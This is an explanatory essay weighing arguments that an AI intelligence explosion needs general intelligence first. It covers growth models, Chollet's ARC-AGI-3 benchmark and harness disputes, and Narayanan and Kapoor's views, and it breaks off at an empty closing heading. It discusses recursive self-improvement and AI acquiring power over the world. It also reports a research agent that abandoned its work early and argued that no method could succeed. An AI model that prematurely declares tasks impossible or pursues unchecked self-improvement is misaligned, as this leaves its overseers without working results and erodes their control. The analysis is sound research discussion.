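# Skeptics who argue that an AI intelligence explosion needs general intelligence first

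## The feedback loop and the step the skeptics dispute

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems speed up the development of AI until it far exceeds human ability. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Many people in the field expect this to begin with systems that are excellent at programming and machine-learning research, even if they remain poor at much else.

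Four well-known writers suspect that skill at AI research will not advance AI very far without general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to do or learn whatever a human can. François Chollet is a software engineer who created ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests of how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who write together about the limits of AI. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone. They doubt different parts of the process.

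### From Good's machine to a narrower one

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

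Good assumed that his machine was general. It beats people at everything, including machine design, so he did not have to ask whether design requires an ability the machine lacks. The weak point is his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of something other than intelligence.

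The current version of the argument drops Good's assumption. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a system that can do every task in AI research and development, and don't require it to do anything outside that field. There are decent reasons to expect such a system fairly early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have a commercial motive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff work.

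Cunningham and colleagues formalize this point by splitting AI ability into a narrow ability to find better algorithms and a broad ability to do economically valuable work. Only the narrow ability appears in their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. They admit that separating the two so cleanly is a strong simplification, and think an acceleration might extend to easily checked work in general, including much of mathematics and coding.

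Eth and Davidson's definition of a system that does all of AI research covers anything a remote research worker at a leading AI company does, from framing questions to interpreting results. A skeptic can fairly argue that a system with that range is already a good part of the way to general intelligence, and that "good at coding" describes a much narrower system.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which does not yet exist. Other writers use the phrase for AI that speeds up human developers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found that some use "self-improvement" even for a model that revises its own answer before giving it.

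### Around the loop

Each turn of the loop begins with an idea, such as a guess that some change to the training data or architecture will give a better model. Someone turns the idea into code and runs it as an experiment, which uses computing time. Someone then judges whether the gain is real, whether it will hold at a larger scale, and whether to continue. The changes that survive go into a full training run, and the new model takes over part of the work of developing its successor.

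AI has advanced furthest in coding. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. Coding is a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check the result automatically. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits much of the recent progress to training that rewards models for answers that can be checked this way.

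Ideas and judgment are harder to check, and the evidence on how well AI handles them is mixed. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering, but they chose hypotheses badly and did not start over when an approach had plainly failed. But Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. What AI can and cannot do therefore does not divide neatly into engineering and judgment.

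Experiments and training runs are another kind of limit, since they take chips and time however clever the researcher is. A large training run can last three months or more. Researchers can still use a software improvement in their work almost at once, while factories take years to deliver better chips. Most of the recent argument is therefore about software alone and assumes a fixed stock of chips.

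The last link in the loop requires a better model to produce better research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model can improve on general tasks without improving at the particular research activities that hold development back.

### Three claims about generality

"Generality must come first" can mean that a system needs general intelligence to start the loop, to keep it accelerating, or to turn its output into power over the world. Someone can hold one of these claims while rejecting the others.

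Marcus comes closest to claiming that the loop can't start without general intelligence. He regards faster coding as a better tool for people, and thinks general intelligence requires new ideas that such tools won't supply. If he is right, the later stages hardly matter. One reply draws on the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), in which self-amplification begins when feedback becomes strong enough to cross a stability boundary, not at a particular level of intelligence. This answers Marcus only if narrow systems can produce feedback that strong, which is the point in dispute.

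The claim about acceleration is that narrow systems might start the loop and speed up the parts they are good at, but then be held back by the parts they are not. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each taking half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, the total falls by at most half. Some components also have little room to improve, such as code that already uses its chip at 50% efficiency and so can become at most twice as efficient.

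Chollet comes closest to this second claim. He measures intelligence by how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to master a new task, and a loop that keeps accelerating will keep producing new tasks. But in his 2017 essay, he denies that generality would be enough to cause an explosion. According to a summary of the essay that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the present bottleneck on intelligence is our environment, not our brain.

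Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the claim about power. They think better AI research would not bring sudden superintelligence, because so much depends on what a system can do outside the laboratory. Some of their opponents partly agree. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, likewise treats imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation of the world as three separate predictions, so a person could expect self-improvement soon and still think the transformation is decades away.

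### When a loop speeds up

Feedback alone does not produce an explosion. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without setting off runaway progress. Economists use Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to tell when a feedback loop accelerates, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies that model to AI.

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful research work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E be research effort. The model is

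growth rate of S = θ · E^λ · S^(−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to extra effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress; below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Doubling S doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run, so E is proportional to S. Putting that into the equation leaves

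growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

with c another constant. Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), and so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, the factor is 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 4.9, 4.0 and 3.2 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 28 months. The formula gives infinite progress after 32 months, which is impossible, so the model must stop describing reality before then.

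With the balance reversed (λ = 0.7 and β = 1), the factor is 2^(0.3), or about 1.23. The first four doublings take 6, 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months, and ten doublings take about 15 years. AI still does all the research and the feedback is still positive, but progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows.

Most papers report the ratio λ/β, usually written r. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The ratio shows whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between the two exponents. Eth and Davidson also work through an example with r = 0.7. They set λ at 1, so β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the case above.

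Nobody knows the value of r with much confidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of the three the 90% range reaches below 1. Epoch AI's best data, from the chess program Stockfish, give an estimate of 0.83. When Ho and Whitfill also account for the computing power that experiments need, the effective return falls by a factor of about three, to below 1.

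Chan and colleagues average the Ho and Whitfill figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 gives a β of about 0.72, almost exactly the accelerating case above, and the tenfold rise then takes nearly two years. The conclusion still holds with this correction, provided that r is that high and AI does all the research.

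### If people keep part of the work

The skeptics dispute the second proviso. If people still have to do some of the work, doubling S does not double research effort, and the formula no longer holds.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks that are all needed, only some of which AI can do. People concentrate on the rest, which become the bottleneck. However cheap AI labor gets, total research can never exceed L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

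With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, a system that can do half the tasks raises research output to at most about six times what people could produce alone. At nine tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. These figures depend heavily on σ. If σ is zero, meaning that no task can make up for another, the limit at nine tenths is only ten times. An argument for a low limit therefore requires either that people still do a large share of the research or that other tasks can barely make up for the ones they do.

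In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen without full automation if two things happen fast enough. AI must get cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do must keep shrinking. Tadepalli ran the model many times over the plausible range of inputs and found an explosion in 49% of cases. The first condition is more likely to fail. On the central estimates, the fall in running costs barely clears its threshold of 1, at 1.07, while the spread of AI to new tasks clears the same threshold easily, at 3.45. This is a difficulty for the view that a lack of generality is the main obstacle.

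The 3.45 figure is very uncertain, though, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derives it from the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and treats the tasks AI can't yet do as longer ones on the same scale. If some of them differ in kind, as choosing a worthwhile hypothesis may, then progress on longer tasks is little help in predicting when AI will manage them. The model also assumes that the human share shrinks toward zero. If it leveled off above zero instead, the ceiling would level off too, and the loop would eventually slow down, possibly after a very large speedup.

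Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest that the current feedback loop is too weak for the acceleration to sustain itself. For this to change, they estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the increase at roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it has been rising.

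## Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning, limited by its surroundings

François Chollet has made two separate arguments, somewhat in tension, that bear on an intelligence explosion. In his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that no machine, however intelligent, could set off runaway progress, because its surroundings would limit it. Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed a definition of intelligence under which a system can be very skilled but have little intelligence. This second argument led to the ARC-AGI tests and applies most directly to systems that are good at coding and little else.

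The essay was aimed at the idea of a "seed AI", a version of Good's machine that starts out only slightly better than people at solving problems in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined that term in 1998, answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.)

### Is any intelligence general?

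Chollet's first premise is that every intelligence is specialized, as human intelligence is for being human. He suggests that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

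The essay's use of the theorem is its weakest part. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called using the theorem to argue that AI is limited "not a promising sign". The theorem covers all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern, but the real world is full of patterns.

Yudkowsky makes the point with coin flips. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does best on a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to any coin: after M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M+1)/(M+N+2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule misses the pattern when heads and tails strictly alternate, but a person spots it at once. So the person is a more general learner than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess. The ranking would be meaningless only in a world where every sequence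 was equally likely.

Chollet's octopus example is a better argument. Yudkowsky replies that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly airplanes, and that a machine might need three days of practice rather than the lifetime Chollet imagines. Nobody disputes that a general learner needs some experience of each new problem, but Chollet's conclusion depends on it needing a lot, and his essay gives no reason to think it does.

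### The brain and its surroundings

Chollet's second premise is that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago had a small vocabulary, no writing and few problems to practice on. Even today, he argues, people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power over the world or solve the great outstanding problems. (Aaronson's response was "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?")

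Chollet argues that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He thinks civilization as a whole may one day build a superhuman AI, but that such an AI could not build a smarter one by itself, just as a single person could not build a superhuman AI alone.

Yudkowsky objects that differences among people are a poor guide to what is possible, since all human brains share nearly the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that isn't evidence that humans can't reach the Moon. A machine also doesn't always need civilization's help. People took centuries to build up their knowledge of Go, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself.

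Go is a very favorable example, though, because it lacks the bottleneck Chollet describes. The whole environment is a board and a few rules, so a computer can play millions of games at its own speed and determine the winner of each with certainty. AI research is only partly like this, since small experiments run quickly but large training runs don't.

Yudkowsky accounts for this in a thought experiment. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to share ordinary computers, he guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That would still be enormous, and it makes Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in AI design hard to believe. But a researcher could accept Yudkowsky's figure and still expect the speedup never to become an explosion. In the growth model, a fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold increase in research effort means a λ of about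 0.57, and progress then accelerates only if β is lower still.

Chollet was right that civilization's accumulated knowledge matters, since language models owe most of their ability to text that people wrote. But Yudkowsky had asked why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and training on that text more or less does this. Chollet's comparison with one isolated person is also no longer persuasive, because the systems that people now expect to automate research would run as thousands of copies working together.

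### Does self-improvement run in a straight line?

The essay's last step is about systems that already improve themselves. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, and money earns more money, yet neither has exploded. Chollet attributes this to bottlenecks in other parts of the system or to counterreactions. His main example is science. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half century before, although the resources for science had grown enormously.

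In the growth model, linear progress means β exceeds λ by 1, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take about 511 years, which is too slow for an intelligence explosion.

But a historian judges progress in physics on a different scale from the model's S. If computers became ten times faster every decade, a historian might describe each decade's progress as equal, even though the underlying growth was exponential. We therefore can't determine the value of β − λ from Chollet's observation. It is decent evidence that discoveries get harder to find, but that is already an assumption of the model.

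Yudkowsky answers that world GDP has grown exponentially for a long time despite every bottleneck. This example refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. It doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion would occur, because exponential growth at a constant rate has a constant doubling time.

Yudkowsky mostly agrees with Chollet about the facts of recent science but disagrees about the cause. He blames bureaucracy and the need to teach each new human from scratch. The need for teaching matters for AI because a company can copy a trained model. Chollet himself notes that scientists need ever longer training and work in ever narrower fields, and copying avoids much of this.

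Only the essay's claim about bottlenecks remains, and the need for computing power in experiments supports it. But that claim doesn't depend on whether the AI is narrow or general, since a fully general AI would have to wait for the same training runs. Anyone arguing that generality must come first needs to draw on Chollet's later work.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In 2019 Chollet turned to the question of how to compare the intelligence of two systems. His answer was a formula for skill-acquisition efficiency, or how cheaply a system learns new tasks. In simplified form:

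intelligence = average over a range of tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system already knows about a task when it starts. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty, between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution that the training material doesn't provide. The full formula defines all three using the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, and gives more weight to tasks that matter more. Nobody can calculate such lengths exactly, so the formula is more a way of thinking about tests than a usable test.

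Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 1, in arbitrary units. The first needs 2 units of experience and scores 0.6/(1+2) = 0.2. The second needs 11 and scores 0.6/(1+11) = 0.05. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second.

This is why great skill at coding doesn't demonstrate intelligence in Chollet's sense. Developers train models on vast amounts of existing code and then on practice problems a computer can grade, so the experience term is huge. Many programming tasks also resemble ones in the training data, which lowers the difficulty term. With enough data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill.

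A system that needed a great deal of experience to learn AI research might still sustain the feedback loop, because it would produce better AI as long as that experience was easy to get. Chollet's measure becomes an objection only if research keeps producing problems where experience is scarce. Some research probably does, since nobody can give a model a million full-scale training runs to practice on, and an untried method has no past examples. How much of the research is like this is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

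Whether the 2019 account is consistent with the 2017 essay depends on what "general" means. Chollet still holds that intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, so he can still deny that anything is intelligent in an absolute sense. But he now compares systems across a very wide range of tasks, roughly the range humans can manage, and ranks some systems as more general than others. That is close to what Yudkowsky asked for with his coins. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. This definition is compatible with a machine later learning much more efficiently than people do, so the first premise of the 2017 essay no longer counts against an explosion.

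### ARC-AGI-3

The most direct test of Chollet's view is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player sees a 64×64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions an AI needs on each level with the number people need when seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The baseline is demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes an estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

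The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These models could already program well, so the results seemed to strongly support Chollet. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

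Part of the problem was the harness, the software around the model that handles its memory and repeated calls. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model kept a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and in long histories it lost the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

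Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and allowing general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports one kind of score with its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and another with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

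In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Later models have done about as well or better, according to ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which describes the foundation's December 4 announcement. The scores in the table are for games that ARC Prize does not publish.

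| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Memory clearly matters a lot, but the headline goes too far if it means that the model contributed little. Two comparisons show a large improvement in the model itself. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra under similar conditions got nearly everything right on the unpublished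 ones. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

Testing with the adapter also gives a fairer comparison with people, because the adapter contains no information about the games and the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after each move.

Custom harnesses can raise existing models' scores without changing their weights. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan their moves. The models reached about 99% on the public games, though the team reran the games with weaker scores using a second model and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a similar approach that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with far fewer resources, running an openly available model on a single graphics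 card. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. In Chollet's terms, the designers of such a harness have supplied some of the priors, so the score partly reflects their own understanding of what the games require.

A larger gap between the test and the formula is that ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes inside a game and ignores everything it learned beforehand. Training a model on thousands of similar games would raise its score on the test, but the formula would count that training against the model. Using fewer actions than people is therefore good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but much weaker evidence that it is as intelligent as a person by the 2019 definition.

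Even so, the results are some evidence against the idea that coding skill and general learning are separate. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. The custom harnesses had models write actual programs. In each case, the model learned an unfamiliar task by doing something very like programming. If that carries over to other fields, a system built for coding may become more general than Chollet's argument implies.

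It may not carry over to research. The games are small, their rules don't change without warning, and a wrong guess wastes a few moves. Testing a research hypothesis can take weeks and give an ambiguous result.

### Chollet's later position

As of March 2026, Chollet expected AGI in the early 2030s. In a podcast episode that month, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), he explained why coding agents had suddenly become so good and why language models remain limited where a computer can't check the answer. He thinks general intelligence may require a fundamentally different approach, and his company, Ndea, is trying to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs. If he is right, agents that speed up work on today's models could be speeding up research in the wrong direction.

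Those remarks came before any model had scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation has since begun work on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027. Faisal says it targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas. Its organizers grant that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them, and they cite the recent proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. But proving the Riemann hypothesis seems to require a new idea, so the organizers will need to define more clearly how inventing something differs from working through a problem. Still, invention is much closer to the first step of the feedback loop than puzzle games are.

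Chollet wrote in 2017 that self-improvement "will keep happening in the age of AI" at a roughly linear pace. A test score is a poor measure of that pace, because it stays near zero until a model can play at all and can't go past 100% afterward. The rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months is therefore weak evidence against his claim, even though it doesn't look linear.

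## Narayanan and Kapoor: why better AI research would not bring sudden superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI could speed up AI research enormously, but they doubt that the rest of the world would change as fast. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and have since developed it in a newsletter of the same name. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed whole economies, but over decades.

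Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about AI's effects on society, and they think this part would hold even if AI research sped up without limit. A smaller part, which they expanded in 2026, is about the research itself, and only that part is directly relevant to whether the feedback loop accelerates.

### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor picture progress in computing as a ladder, where each rung is a method that reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Before machine learning, programmers had to work out the logic of every task by hand. Machine learning let them collect examples instead. Large language models removed much of that work too, so a developer can now build a translation program with very little effort.

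Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people on the ladder can't tell how many rungs are above them, including how many lie below AGI, an imagined top rung where a system does everything and nobody has to develop applications. Once programmable computers existed, the pioneers of AI thought that only the software was missing, and the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Today's candidates for the last step include larger models, general-purpose agents and learning from few examples, and any of these could turn out to be several steps. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only on some tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results have since extended that range, though nobody knows how far it now reaches.

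The ladder can't be used to predict how fast progress will be, however. Automated researchers might climb the remaining rungs in two years or in fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about what happens after a rung has been climbed.

### From a better model to a changed economy

A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and then organizations and laws have to adapt to it, with delays at each stage.

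Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars collect better data, but the process took two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Products also need knowledge that people in an organization have never written down, and they need to be reliable. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that leading models had become far more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy is much more useful if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks than if it might fail at any of them.

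Adoption takes time even when a product works. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The lag is much longer in high-stakes fields. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on statistical techniques from decades ago. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

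Adaptation is the slowest stage. Factory owners who only replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, after owners had rebuilt factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Electricity may be a poor comparison, though. Unlike a motor, an AI system that learned on the job might pick up a company's unwritten knowledge in weeks, and the company could then copy the system. Narayanan points out that "drop-in replacement" failed with electricity, but that is weak evidence about a machine that can learn. But this objection requires a system that can learn almost any job. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre elsewhere would still face all of these delays, at least until it had built a more general successor. So the objection supports a version of the generality-first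 claim, in which general ability makes a sudden change in society possible.

Scott Alexander replied to the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast. In one reader's paraphrase, he argues that teenagers learn to drive within hours because they need so little data. If that is right, the two decades spent on self-driving cars partly reflect inefficient learning methods, which better AI research could fix. The comparison leaves out the some sixteen years teenagers have already spent learning how objects and people move, which Chollet would count as priors. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that future AI must develop as slowly as self-driving cars have.

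In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035. She objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still come to differ from those of past technologies. In a 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had described their thesis as "a very weak claim" and as a way to understand how AI affects society, not a forecast of particular effects. That makes the thesis easier to defend, but it is compatible with too many outcomes to rule out a sudden one.

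The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labor market but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their May 2026 answer, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. An AI system with very narrow skills could therefore do sudden harm, and slow adoption would not protect against it. They argue instead that society can strengthen its defenses against misuse, as it did when automated tools became far better than people at finding software flaws.

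### What they say about self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay discusses recursive self-improvement in one short passage. They say it may be possible and could bring "unbounded speedups in methods". But they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single decisive moment, because AI development already relies heavily on AI.

They also doubt that more research reliably means more progress. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations that found new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. This is a decent warning about using AI to produce large numbers of papers. It applies less well inside a company, where an idea only has to improve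 the next model rather than win citations.

In a 2025 conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would not be "an exception to these patterns", meaning patterns of adoption. But these patterns do little to slow a self-improvement loop inside an AI company, which builds its own research tools and is the first to use them, with no hospital or regulator to convince. Slow adoption elsewhere might reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but it doesn't stop the loop.

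By July 2026 Narayanan was more cautious. In the keynote he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. He still argued that nothing a company achieves in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his view, self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are four separate kinds of progress, and none implies any other. He expects present models to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improve, but thinks a superintelligence would still have to wait for clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years.

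Narayanan also complained that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different achievements. At one extreme, a model proposes many small changes to its own design and keeps whatever tests well, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (an automated search for the best settings). At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose work improves AI. He thinks self-improvement is achievable for qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, but much harder for creativity, because nobody has a clear test for it. He hypothesizes that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, and that current AI can't do this.

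Kapoor and Narayanan took a position on the loop itself in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026). They expect faster progress on narrow tasks such as efficiency, but don't think it will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. One reason is Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

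Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The authors write that even a hundredfold speedup of the parts AI can do might have only a small overall effect. Whether the effect is small depends almost entirely on p. Narayanan estimates that coding was about a third of a software engineer's work, so making coding a hundred times faster would make the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast. If AI could do 99% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job would be about 50 times as fast. The authors don't estimate p for AI research, so we can't tell from the law alone whether the speedup would be small.

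Their concession about efficiency also matters because, in the growth model, more efficient software adds automated researchers without adding chips. The loop would still stall only if the extra researchers were of little use on the parts of research that a computer can't check. Kapoor and Narayanan have tested whether AI can do that kind of work.

### An experiment on open-ended research

Narayanan and Kapoor worked with Kirgis and colleagues on the experiment that Salvaggio describes, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The first was whether changing a language model's internal weights can control its personality traits. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data has become inaccurate because the data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8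 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments.

The agents managed the engineering, but researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. On the second question, however, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small or artificial tests, and then argued that no method of the required kind could work. It still had 110 hours left. An AI reviewer built into the setup repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and they added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared.

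This is useful evidence that an AI can be good at engineering and still have poor research judgment. But it covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also acknowledge that companies may not need this kind of open-ended research to improve their models.

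The result may not last, either. Only two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3. The AI reviewers also raised many of the same objections as the human graders. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train models on their verdicts, and research judgment would become more like a verifiable task. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but because both papers were bad, they couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected any paper.

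### Intelligence and power

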